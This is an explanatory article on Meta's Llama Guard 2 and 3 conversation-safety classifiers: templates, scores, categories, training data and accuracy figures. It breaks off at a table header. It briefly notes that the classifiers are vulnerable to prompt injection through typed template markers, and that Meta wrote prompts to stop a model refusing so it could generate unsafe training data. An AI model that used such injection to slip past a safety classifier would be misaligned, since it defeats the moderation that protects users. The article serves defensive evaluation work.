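# Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3: Meta's 2024 safety classifiers for chatbot conversations

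## What the two classifiers do and how to run them

Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 are language models that label conversations with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Meta released both in 2024 with open weights, so developers can download them and run them on their own machines. Meta (2024) introduced Llama Guard 2 on April 18 with the Llama 3 models, and Llama Guard 3 followed in July with Llama 3.1. A developer runs the classifier alongside a chatbot and gives it either a user's message or the chatbot's reply. The classifier outputs the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" with a code for the kind of harm, such as S1 for violent crimes. The developer's own software then blocks the message, logs it or lets it through.

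Chatbot makers train their models to refuse many harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may want a stricter or looser policy than the model's maker chose. Meta's guide for developers using Llama 2 recommended checking everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out. Tools for screening online posts already existed, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard*, the paper on the first model of the series, that these tools fell short in four ways. They did not distinguish a user asking for something from an AI system supplying it. Each enforced one fixed policy. Developers could use them only through an API, so they could not retrain them for a particular use. And they ran on small models, which are less capable than large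 language models.

### The original design

Inan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to follow one kind of instruction. Each instruction contains a numbered list of categories of unsafe content, a statement of whose messages to judge, the conversation, and the format for the answer. Llama Guard 2 and 3 keep this design.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the "agent" (the chatbot) advises going to the zoo and stealing one. Prompt classification judges the user's message, and the correct output here is "safe" because the question is harmless. Response classification judges the agent's message, and the correct output is "unsafe" followed by O3, the code for Criminal Planning. If someone instead asks for help with a burglary and the chatbot declines, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe. A single label for the whole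 exchange would not show which message was unsafe. The same model does both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

Llama Guard 3 gives a similar result in an example from Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Given a request for instructions on stealing a llama from the zoo, the model outputs "unsafe" and S2, the code for Non-Violent Crimes.

The list of categories is in the prompt, so a developer can edit the policy without retraining the model. If the developer deletes a category, the model should stop flagging that kind of content. Inan and colleagues trained for this by taking unsafe examples, removing the violated category from the instruction, and changing the correct answer to "safe". A developer can also add a category with a description alone (zero-shot prompting) or a description and two to four examples (few-shot prompting).

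In the forum thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, one of the model's developers replied that Llama Guard 2 adapts better than its predecessor to other people's moderation policies, but may still generalize poorly to categories far from the usual subjects of content moderation. The developer first suggested further training on the new categories. So editing the prompt is probably enough to catch, say, violence under a slightly different definition, but probably not to catch off-topic questions.

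### One classification, step by step

Both classifiers take a filled-in template as input. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* page and its page for version 3, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, give nearly the same template, with blanks for the role ("User" or "Agent"), the categories and the messages. For a prompt check, the conversation must leave out the agent's reply. A response check requires both messages, because an answer such as "go to the zoo" is hard to judge without the question.

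The template for both newer versions contains an instruction to assess only the last message from the chosen role, whereas Meta's template for the original covered that role's messages in general. In a long chat, this keeps one bad message from affecting every later verdict. But the developer has to run the classifier each time a new message arrives, or twice per exchange to check both sides.

The markers around the category list and the conversation are ordinary text with no special status in the model's vocabulary, so a user could type them into a message. Meta warns that both versions may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a user writes text to alter the classifier's instructions.

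Most developers won't fill in the template by hand. The sample code in Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 (the document published with the model) uses Transformers, a widely used Python library that inserts the messages automatically from version 4.43 onward. A list of messages that ends with the user's message gives a prompt check, and one that ends with the chatbot's gives a response check. The model's 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta also offers an 8-bit version whose file is about 40% smaller.

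In the sample conversation on both versions' model cards, a user has forgotten how to "kill" a process in Linux, and the assistant explains the command. The classifier outputs "safe", although a keyword filter would flag the conversation.

Developers can also get a numeric score from the classifier's verdict. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The verdict comes first in the output, and "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability of "unsafe" at that position can serve as a score from 0 to 1. Developers then pick a threshold and treat anything that scores above it as unsafe. Meta used 0.5 in its tests of Llama Guard 2, according to the copy of the model card on Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* page.

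In ctdfuji's forum thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a participant printed the probabilities for two conversations. In one, a question about Linux, "safe" had a probability of 0.9998. In the other, a user felt low and the assistant advised going to a bar and getting wasted. "Unsafe" had a probability of 0.9747, but the category was much less certain. The code was S2 (Non-Violent Crimes), an odd label for bad advice about drinking, and its digit had a probability of 0.7283.

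Meta describes the score for both Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as the probability of the first token. But with Meta's sample code, Llama Guard 3 generates line breaks before the verdict, so the first token is blank and its probability carries no information about safety. In *Tutorial*, LuisVasquezBSC works around this by adding two line breaks to the end of the prompt, so that the verdict is the next token, and then looking up the probability of "unsafe" whether or not the model generated it. This gives the Linux conversation a score of 0.00004.

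ctdfuji's thread contains a smaller error. The printed example gives 39257 as the vocabulary number of "unsafe", but a later snippet reads the probability of number 39527, with two digits swapped. Anyone who copies that snippet gets the probability of an unrelated token, presumably close to zero, which would make every conversation look harmless. LuisVasquezBSC's code avoids the problem by looking the number up from the word.

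Comparing the score to a fixed threshold also makes the verdicts repeatable. If the software instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a message with a score of 0.6 is labeled "unsafe" in about six runs out of ten and "safe" in the others.

The category codes have no such score. An output of "unsafe" with S1 and S3 doesn't include a separate probability that the message violates S3. To get one, Inan and colleagues ran the model once per category, with only that category in the prompt, which takes 14 runs for the full list in Llama Guard 3. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) instead describes searching through the likely outputs token by token and adding up the probabilities of those that contain a given code. A plain block-or-allow decision doesn't require category scores.

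### How to measure a classifier

A lower threshold catches more unsafe messages and flags more harmless ones. Several standard measures describe this trade-off, and Meta reports most of its results in them. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 1,000 responses, of which 100 are truly unsafe, and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
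| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 36 | 864 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 80 / (80 + 36) = 0.69. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.74 here. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, here 36 / 900 = 0.04.

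How an FPR of 0.04 affects users depends on how rare unsafe messages are. Suppose the same classifier runs on 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe. Recall is still 0.80 and the FPR is still 0.04, but the classifier now raises 396 false alarms and 80 correct ones, so precision drops to 0.17 and F1 to 0.28. F1 scores from two test sets with different shares of unsafe material are therefore not directly comparable, and a good F1 on a test set where half the items are unsafe is weak evidence that the classifier will work well in a product where unsafe messages are rare.

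All of these figures are for a single threshold, while AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds. Computing it involves gradually lowering the threshold, plotting precision against recall at each step, and measuring the area under the curve. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that assigns random scores gets roughly the share of unsafe items in the test set, which is 0.1 for the table above. AUPRC requires a score for every item. Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4, an OpenAI model that they prompted to act as a classifier, because GPT-4 did not provide these scores.

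### Six, eleven and fourteen categories

Inan and colleagues wrote their own list of six categories for the original model, as a sample, not a standard. Meta gave each category rules about what a chatbot should not do and what it can do. Under Guns and Illegal Weapons, for instance, a chatbot can discuss the arguments for and against owning firearms but should not help plan a firearms crime.

For Llama Guard 2, Meta switched to an outside list of hazards from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers best known for benchmarks of computing speed. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), published in April 2024, set out the list's 13 categories. Several Meta employees co-wrote the paper. The draft benchmark had test prompts for only seven categories and left the other six (Specialized Advice, Privacy, Intellectual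 Property, Elections, Defamation and Sexual Content) for later versions. Llama Guard 2 covers 11 of the 13 categories, and Llama Guard 3 covers all 13 and adds one of Meta's own.

| No. | Original Llama Guard (O) | Llama Guard 2 (S) | Llama Guard 3 (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Violence and Hate | Violent Crimes | Violent Crimes |
| 2 | Sexual Content | Non-Violent Crimes | Non-Violent Crimes |
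| 3 | Criminal Planning | Sex-Related Crimes | Sex-Related Crimes |
| 4 | Guns and Illegal Weapons | Child Sexual Exploitation | Child Sexual Exploitation |
| 5 | Regulated or Controlled Substances | Specialized Advice | Defamation |
| 6 | Self-Harm | Privacy | Specialized Advice |
| 7 | – | Intellectual Property | Privacy |
| 8 | – | Indiscriminate Weapons | Intellectual Property |
| 9 | – | Hate | Indiscriminate Weapons |
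| 10 | – | Suicide & Self-Harm | Hate |
| 11 | – | Sexual Content | Suicide & Self-Harm |
| 12 | – | – | Sexual Content |
| 13 | – | – | Elections |
| 14 | – | – | Code Interpreter Abuse |

Meta left Elections and Defamation out of version 2 because judging them requires current facts and a way to check whether a statement is true, and a classifier that sees only the conversation has neither. For example, whether a chatbot's claim that the polls close at nine is harmful misinformation depends on the place and the year. For these two categories, Meta advised pairing Llama Guard 2 with other tools, such as a system that checks claims against retrieved documents.

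Llama Guard 3 includes both categories, but the difficulty remains. Meta warns that judging Defamation, Intellectual Property and Elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems for products where those hazards matter a lot. A flag for S5 or S13 is best treated as a reason to check a message about a sensitive claim, and the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

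The fourteenth category, Code Interpreter Abuse (S14), covers responses in which a chatbot tries to use an attached code-running tool for an attack. Meta's examples are denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working), container escape (breaking out of the sealed environment in which the code runs) and privilege escalation (gaining permissions that the program should not have). The standard list in the version 3 prompt guide stops at S13 because the page also covers a smaller 1-billion-parameter model that Meta did not optimize for S14. Developers who copy that list for the 8-billion-parameter model need to add S14 themselves.

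Meta also worded the categories differently in the model card and the prompt guide, which can matter in borderline cases. The model card defines Sexual Content as responses that contain erotica, while the longer description in the prompt guide also includes depictions of nude adults. For Specialized Advice, the prompt guide mentions only financial, medical and legal advice, while the model card also includes claims that dangerous activities or objects are safe.

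The change in category numbers is a more serious trap. Meta inserted Defamation at S5 in Llama Guard 3, which moved Specialized Advice from S5 to S6 and every later category down by one. A product might send users to a crisis line whenever the classifier reports S10, which is Suicide & Self-Harm in version 2. If the developer switches to version 3 and changes nothing else, the product will send people who write hateful messages to the crisis line and file messages about suicide (now S11) under Sexual Content. No error message would appear, since S10 and S11 are valid codes in both versions. The safest arrangement is for the software to take its labels from the same list that it writes into the prompt. Llama Guard 4 also has Defamation at S5 and Specialized Advice at S6, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* page, so the numbering changed between versions 2 and 3.

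MLCommons has since revised the taxonomy, so Llama Guard 3 follows the 2024 draft rather than the current standard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper on version 1.0 of the benchmark, lists 12 categories and places elections under Specialized Advice, with financial, health and legal advice. Under S13 in Llama Guard 3, a response is unsafe if it contains false information about how, when or where to vote. Under AILuminate, the people who label responses ignore accuracy and look for a disclaimer, so they don't need current facts. A wrong polling time with a disclaimer therefore violates S13 but not the AILuminate standard, and the reverse is true of a correct time without one.

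Version 3 also added official support for seven languages besides English: French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Inan and colleagues had trained the original Llama Guard only on English examples and did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. Vidgen and colleagues created the hazard categories for English and cautioned that the categories might not apply equally well elsewhere. Version 3 introduced tool support too. It covers code interpreter abuse, and Meta optimized it for chatbots that call a search engine and write their answers from the results.

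| | Original Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Release | December 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| Languages | English | None listed on the model card | Eight |
| Tool support | None | None listed | Search and code interpreter calls |

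## How they were trained, documented and credited

Meta published far more about how it trained the original Llama Guard than about versions 2 and 3. But the three models share much of their English training data, so the first paper is still the best source on what the later two were trained on.

### The original dataset

Inan and colleagues took their prompts from conversations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had gathered for research on harmful chatbot behavior. They kept only the first human message of each conversation. An internal version of Llama then wrote new responses, which included both compliant answers and refusals. Meta's in-house red team (people who try to provoke models into bad behavior) gave each prompt-response pair four labels: a verdict on the prompt, a verdict on the response, and a category for each.

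This produced 13,997 prompts, each with one response. About half of the prompts were safe, and most of the unsafe ones fell into a few categories. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, 3,915 were about Criminal Planning, 166 about Guns and Illegal Weapons, and 89 about Self-Harm. The researchers randomly assigned three quarters of the data to training and the rest to testing. So the model learned to recognize self-harm in prompts from roughly 67 examples, and its test score for that category is based on roughly 22.

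Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 data-center GPUs. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters, was 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the batch size was two. Inan and colleagues describe this as about one pass over the training data. That roughly fits if each GPU handled two examples per step, because 500 steps would then cover 8,000 examples, and the training split has about 10,500 pairs.

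Meta kept the labeled data private. But Anthropic's prompts are public, so an outside team could label them the same way, use the same settings and get a similar model.

### Flipping the label in version 2

Meta relabeled this training set for Llama Guard 2's 11 new categories, according to the copy of the model card on Hugging Face. The old labels would not have carried over automatically. For example, the original Guns and Illegal Weapons category covered both homemade guns and nerve gas, but version 2 puts homemade guns under Non-Violent Crimes and nerve gas under Indiscriminate Weapons. Meta doesn't say whether people or a model did the relabeling.

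Privacy and Intellectual Property had no counterpart in the old list, so Meta presumably needed new examples for them. According to the card, the validation set includes samples held out from "additional Llama 3 safety data", which implies that Meta trained on the rest of that data. The card doesn't give the size of this additional data.

Meta also added what it calls hard samples. To make each one, it took an existing example and prompted Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, to write an alternate policy that would reverse the correct label.

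Suppose a user asks how lock picking works and the chatbot explains it (an invented example). Under the usual policy the response is safe, since lock picking is a legal hobby in many places. Llama 2 70B might then write a policy that forbids any explanation of how to defeat a lock. The conversation is the same, but the correct answer is now "unsafe". A classifier that looks only at the conversation will give the same answer both times, so it has to use the policy to get both right.

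The deleted-category examples in the original model's training already taught it to check which categories are listed. But a model could learn to do this from the category names alone and ignore the descriptions under them. Rewriting the description removes that shortcut. It can also change an example from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe, whereas deleting a category can only change an unsafe example to a safe one.

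This should help, but there is little public evidence that it does. Meta doesn't say how many hard samples it made, whether anyone checked that the new policies really flipped the labels, or how the model performs when trained without them. Inan and colleagues did test the effect of the original training. They trained Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 7B further on ToxicChat, a public set of labeled chatbot conversations. Llama Guard performed as well with 20% of that data as Llama 2 did with all of it.

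Meta found that its training set overlapped with the test portion of BeaverTails-30k, a public safety dataset, probably because both started from the same Anthropic prompts. It made its own split of BeaverTails to avoid the overlap. Outsiders who test Llama Guard 2 on the standard split may get scores that are too high, and the same is probably true of Llama Guard 3, which was also trained on the English data.

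### New data in version 3

Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a copy of the model card in Microsoft's model catalog, describes four additions:

- **Multilingual conversations.** These are chats between people and AI systems, some with one exchange and some with several. Meta used both human and synthetic data.
- **Harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.** A question about killing a Linux process is the classic kind. Meta collected such prompts in several languages to reduce false positives.
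- **Answers based on web searches.** Llama 3 wrote responses using results from the Brave Search API.
- **Code interpreter attacks.** One language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another with no safety training wrote the code. A safety-trained model would have refused many of them.

For the safe half of the code data, Meta focused on borderline cases. A script that measures available memory, for example, looks a lot like one that uses up all the memory to crash the machine. A classifier trained only on attacks and ordinary spreadsheets could learn to flag anything that interacts with the system.

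The Llama Team's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper on the main chatbot models, gives more detail in subsection 5.4.7. Meta reused data from its chatbots' safety training and generated more unsafe responses for training by writing prompts to stop a model from refusing. Llama 3 then labeled the generated responses. Human annotators and Llama 3 helped clean the collected samples.

Prompts were much harder to label than responses, for both people and models. Human labels for prompts were slightly better than Llama 3's, especially in borderline cases, though Meta gives no figures. Prompts are probably harder because the user's intent can be unclear. A question about poisons could come from a novelist or a poisoner, while a response that gives a recipe can be judged on its content.

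Using Llama 3 in so many roles could carry its errors over to the classifier. If it tends to misclassify some kind of harmful answer as safe, it may write such answers and label them safe, which would train the classifier to miss them. Human cleaning would remove some of these errors, but without error rates nobody outside Meta can tell how many.

### Who made them

The original Llama Guard paper has eleven named authors, with Hakan Inan as the contact for questions. Meta (2024) published a model card and a short README file for Llama Guard 2, but no paper, and asks people to cite "Llama Team". For Llama Guard 3, Meta asks them to cite the Llama 3 paper, whose listed author is "Llama Team, AI @ Meta".

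That paper ends with two long lists of names, including seven of the original eleven. Two other 2024 papers name people who worked on related models. Two of the eleven also co-wrote the MLCommons paper by Vidgen and colleagues that supplied the hazard categories.

| Original author | Llama 3 paper | Other 2024 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jianfeng Chi | Core contributor | Llama Guard 3 Vision; 1B-INT4 |
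| Kartikeya Upasani | Core contributor | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
| Krithika Iyer | Core contributor | – |
| Yuning Mao | Core contributor | – |
| Hakan Inan | Contributor | – |
| Davide Testuggine | Contributor | MLCommons v0.5 |
| Madian Khabsa | Contributor | – |
| Brian Fuller | – | MLCommons v0.5 |
| Rashi Rungta | – | – |
| Michael Tontchev | – | – |
| Qing Hu | – | – |

The Llama 3 lists don't identify who built the classifier. Core contributors worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and contributors for at least one-fifth. Both lists are alphabetical, and neither includes what each person worked on. A specialist in data storage could be a core contributor, while someone who spent a few intense weeks on Llama Guard 3 might not be listed. So Inan's lower rank doesn't mean a smaller role in the classifier, and the four people missing from the lists may still have been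 working on it.

Other evidence about who trained the later models is just as ambiguous. Cyrus Nikolaidis, a core contributor to Llama 3 whose name is not on the original paper, lists LlamaGuard under "our work" on a personal website without specifying a version. A change log on Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B* page shows that an account called jfchi repeatedly edited the version 3 card, most recently in March 2025. The account belongs to Jianfeng Chi, according to its Hugging Face profile. The edits are good evidence that Chi maintained the card, but weaker evidence about who trained the model.

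Meta named individual authors again in November 2024, when Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) published *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, which describes a version that also reads images. The paper has ten authors. Chi, Ujjwal Karn, Hongyuan Zhan and Eric Smith were the core contributors, Upasani and Mahesh Pasupuleti were the senior authors, and the others were Kate Plawiak, Zacharie Delpierre Coudert, Javier Rando and Yiming Zhang. Ten days later, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) published *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, which describes a compressed model for phones. That paper has 20 authors, with Igor Fedorov, Kate Plawiak, Lemeng Wu, Tarek Elgamal and Naveen Suda as core contributors. Six people are listed on both papers: Chi, Zhan, Smith, Plawiak, Delpierre Coudert and Pasupuleti. They may well have worked on the 8-billion-parameter text model too, but neither paper establishes that.

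### What outsiders can't check

| | Original Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main document | Paper | Model card | Model card and a subsection of the Llama 3 paper |
| Credit | Eleven named authors | "Llama Team" | "Llama Team, AI @ Meta" |
| Size of dataset | 13,997 pairs, with counts by category | Not given | Not given |
| Who labeled it | Meta's red team | Not given for the new labels | People and Llama 3, in unknown shares |
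| Steps, learning rate, hardware | Given | Not given | Not given |
| Meta's own test set | Private, a random quarter of the dataset | Private, sources described | Private, makeup not given |

The missing counts matter most to someone choosing a classifier. The original Llama Guard paper shows that self-harm had very few training examples, so there is good reason to test that category before relying on it. For version 3, a developer with Thai-speaking users can't find out how many Thai conversations Meta trained on. Meta also doesn't say whether it kept the label-flipping samples for version 3, so a developer who plans to write a custom policy can't assume that it did.

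Meta's model card lists Llama Guard 3's base model as Llama 3.1 8B, while subsection 5.4.7 of the paper lists it as Llama 3 8B. These are almost certainly the same model, because the Llama Team says in the paper's introduction that it will call the Llama 3.1 models "Llama 3" for brevity. The difference between the two versions is important because Meta intended the earlier 8B model for English only. The shorthand also leaves it unclear which Llama 3 model labeled the training data, since the family ranges from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

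Fedorov and colleagues trained their small model partly by distillation, which means teaching it to match a larger model's output probabilities. Their paper is unclear about which larger model they used. It is Llama Guard 2 in the introduction and Llama Guard 3 in the section on distillation.

Developers can easily find a model card because it is on the download page, with the sample code and known limitations, and Meta can correct it after release. But corrections don't always reach copies of the card. The copy in Microsoft's catalog lists Code Interpreter Abuse among the 14 categories but omits its definition, while another copy on Hugging Face includes it.

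There is also a case for keeping test sets private. Vidgen and colleagues point out that published test prompts can end up in training data, and that developers may tune their models to a known test. They also acknowledge that outsiders have less reason to trust results from a private test. The overlap with BeaverTails shows that published test prompts do end up in training data.

None of this requires leaving out the number of examples or the learning rate. Chi and colleagues reported 22,500 examples for prompt classification, 40,034 for response classification, 3,600 training steps and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which would all fit on a model card in two lines. Their dataset includes text from Llama Guard 3's training set, but they don't say how much, so their totals don't show how many examples Llama Guard 3 was trained on.

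## Reading Meta's accuracy and false positive figures

Meta's accuracy figures for the two classifiers come mainly from their model cards. The April 2024 card compares Llama Guard 2 with the original Llama Guard, and the July 2024 card compares Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 2. Meta used a different private test set for each card, so scores can't be compared between cards.

### The original against version 2

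For the April card, Meta (2024) ran six classifiers on its internal test set:

| | F1 | FPR | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama Guard | 0.665 | 0.027 | 0.854 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | 0.040 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4 | 0.796 | 0.151 | – |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.347 | 0.030 | 0.669 |
| Azure Content Safety API | 0.519 | 0.245 | – |
| Perspective API | 0.265 | 0.046 | 0.586 |

F1 rose from 0.665 to 0.915, but the FPR also rose, from 0.027 to 0.040. The original's lower FPR doesn't mean that it was better at telling safe content from unsafe. A classifier that labels everything "safe" has an FPR of zero, and the original too often labeled unsafe content "safe".

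Meta doesn't give recall for this test, but you can calculate it from F1 and the FPR if you assume what share of the items were unsafe. Recall was about 0.51 for the original Llama Guard and 0.88 for Llama Guard 2 if half the items were unsafe, or about 0.54 and 0.94 if a quarter were. In both cases, the original missed nearly half of the unsafe items.

Meta attributes the gap to having trained the original Llama Guard on six categories and tested it on eleven. The original had no categories for privacy or intellectual property, for example, so it presumably missed many of those violations. The gap would probably be smaller on the original's own six categories.

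The threshold probably explains some of the gap too. The original Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.854 is high for a classifier with an F1 of only 0.665, which suggests that a threshold of 0.5 was too strict for it on this test. A developer could likely have caught more unsafe content by lowering the threshold. But AUPRC covers all thresholds and it also rose, so version 2 was better at separating safe from unsafe content under the new policy.

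The three commercial services had the same disadvantage as the original Llama Guard, since each enforces its own policy. Meta acknowledges that a model should do better on a test that matches the policy it was built on. The services' low scores are therefore weak evidence that they are bad at their intended jobs.

### What version 2 misses

Meta also broke down version 2's errors on responses by category:

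| Category | Share of unsafe responses missed | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 0.277 | 0.002 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 0.275 | 0.002 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 0.267 | 0.000 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 0.263 | 0.001 |
| Sexual Content | 0.229 | 0.004 |
| Specialized Advice | 0.192 | 0.009 |
| Hate | 0.190 | 0.005 |
| Intellectual Property | 0.099 | 0.004 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 0.082 | 0.009 |
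| Privacy | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Violent Crimes | 0.042 | 0.002 |

These rates count only the responses that the classifier labeled "safe". If it flagged a self-harm response but reported the code for Hate, Meta counted it as caught. Version 2 therefore labeled more than a quarter of the self-harm responses "safe", which fits with how few self-harm examples the original training data contained. Meta doesn't say how many test items each category had, so some of these rates may come from only a few responses.

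A product for teenagers, where self-harm and sexual content matter most, should expect worse results than the overall F1 suggests.

The FPRs in the last column add up to 0.042, close to the overall 0.040, so each one is probably that category's contribution to the total. Non-Violent Crimes and Specialized Advice together account for about 40% of the false alarms. A developer who doesn't need those two categories could probably avoid many false alarms by deleting them from the prompt.

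### Results on public test sets

Meta then used three public datasets. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones or mention sensitive topics, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 prompts labeled for eight categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. BeaverTails contains chatbot responses, and its labelers used a lower threshold for "unsafe" than the one in Meta's policy. MD-Judge is another open classifier, trained partly on BeaverTails. The first number in each cell is F1 and the second is the FPR.

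| | XSTest | BeaverTails | OpenAI Moderation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama Guard | 0.737 / 0.079 | 0.599 / 0.035 | 0.737 / 0.079 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.884 / 0.084 | 0.736 / 0.059 | 0.807 / 0.060 |
| MD-Judge | 0.856 / 0.172 | 0.849 / 0.098 | 0.768 / 0.212 |
| GPT-4 | 0.895 / 0.128 | 0.802 / 0.256 | 0.842 / 0.092 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.576 / 0.040 | 0.284 / 0.056 | 0.788 / 0.156 |

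Meta concludes that version 2 offers the best trade-off on XSTest and OpenAI Moderation. GPT-4 has a higher F1 on all three datasets, but also a higher FPR, so the better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

The original Llama Guard has identical scores on XSTest and OpenAI Moderation, which is suspicious for two unrelated datasets. The repetition is also in Meta's own repository, so whoever made the Hugging Face copy didn't introduce it.

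The original Llama Guard's XSTest FPR of 0.079 is the wrong entry. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so any FPR on it must be a multiple of 1/250, or 0.004. Every other XSTest FPR in the table is (0.084 is 21 prompts, for example), but 0.079 would be 19.75 prompts. OpenAI Moderation has 1,158 safe prompts, according to Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, and 91 or 92 of those would give 0.079. So someone at Meta almost certainly pasted the OpenAI Moderation result into the XSTest column. The original's real XSTest scores are missing from the card, so the table can't show whether false alarms on XSTest rose or fell from the original to version 2.

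Meta also trained version 2 further on BeaverTails to show how it adapts to a different policy. F1 rose from 0.736 to 0.852, about the same as MD-Judge's, and the FPR rose from 0.059 to 0.101. In Liu and colleagues' BeaverTails sample, 55% of the responses were unsafe. If Meta's split was similar, recall rose from about 0.61 to 0.80. That change is worthwhile on a dataset where most responses are unsafe, but in a product where 1% are unsafe, it would catch about 19 more unsafe responses in every 10,000 and flag about 416 more safe ones.

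### Version 3 against version 2

The July card has the following results for English responses, according to Meta:

| | F1 | FPR | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.877 | 0.081 | 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.152 | – |

Llama Guard 3 had half the false positive rate of Llama Guard 2 and a higher F1 score. The earlier change from the original Llama Guard to Llama Guard 2 did not improve both measures.

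The same version 2 model scored worse in the July card than in the April card because the test had changed. Its F1 fell from 0.915 to 0.877, and its FPR rose from 0.040 to 0.081. Anyone who compares version 2's April scores with version 3's July scores will wrongly conclude that the FPR stayed at 0.040 and F1 barely moved.

Meta's July test presumably included Elections and Defamation, which version 2 doesn't cover, so version 2 may have had the same kind of disadvantage the original had in April. That could explain extra misses, but it doesn't obviously explain twice as many false alarms. GPT-4's scores hardly changed between the two model cards, so the July test wasn't simply harder for every model.

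Meta published no internal test that includes both the original Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 2's F1 was 0.25 higher than the original's on one test, and Llama Guard 3's was 0.06 higher than Llama Guard 2's on another, but adding the two gains would be meaningless because the tests differ.

XSTest is public, so it could have linked all three models if the original's entry were right. The July card mentions only that version 3 matched version 2's F1 with a lower FPR. The numbers are in Meta's later card for the 1-billion-parameter model, which Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 3 1B* page reproduces: 0.884 and 0.044 for version 3. Since XSTest's size is known, it's possible to work out the counts behind these scores:

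| | Unsafe prompts caught, of 200 | Safe prompts flagged, of 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 175 | 21 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 167 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 188 | 32 |

On this test, version 3 flagged ten fewer safe prompts than version 2 but missed eight more unsafe ones. It therefore flagged fewer prompts overall, and it isn't clear that it was more accurate.

### Seven other languages

The July card's language results combine prompts and responses. Each cell again gives F1, then the FPR.

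| | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.911 / 0.012 | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.795 / 0.157 |
| German | 0.795 / 0.062 | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.691 / 0.123 |
| Hindi | 0.832 / 0.062 | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.709 / 0.206 |
| Italian | 0.681 / 0.039 | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.753 / 0.204 |
| Portuguese | 0.845 / 0.032 | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.738 / 0.207 |
| Spanish | 0.876 / 0.001 | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.711 / 0.169 |
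| Thai | 0.822 / 0.078 | 0.834 / 0.030 | 0.688 / 0.168 |

Meta summarizes its results as better performance "with much lower false positive rates". That is true for English, German and Thai. The false positive rate fell slightly in Hindi and barely in Italian, but rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish. In French it tripled, although F1 improved. Spanish is the weakest case for upgrading, because F1 stayed the same while the false positive rate rose from almost nothing to 0.023. Meta doesn't give the number of test items per language, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

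F1 rose most in Italian, from 0.681 to 0.873. Version 2 did surprisingly well in most of the other languages, given that its card doesn't list support for any of them. Version 3 also did well in some languages Meta doesn't officially support. The card for the 1-billion-parameter model lists F1 scores of 0.915 in Indonesian and 0.890 in Vietnamese, both higher than the model's score in Thai, which Meta does support.

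Combined figures for prompts and responses hide version 3's lower recall on non-English responses. Elsewhere in the July card, Meta reports prompts and responses separately, with all non-English languages grouped together. Recall in those languages was 0.899 for prompts but 0.805 for responses, compared with 0.931 for English responses. So version 3 missed about one in five unsafe responses in other languages and about one in fourteen in English. The response figure is the relevant one for a developer who plans to check only the chatbot's answers.

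### Search and code tools

| | Search: F1 | Search: FPR | Search: AUPRC | Code: F1 | Code: FPR | Code: AUPRC |
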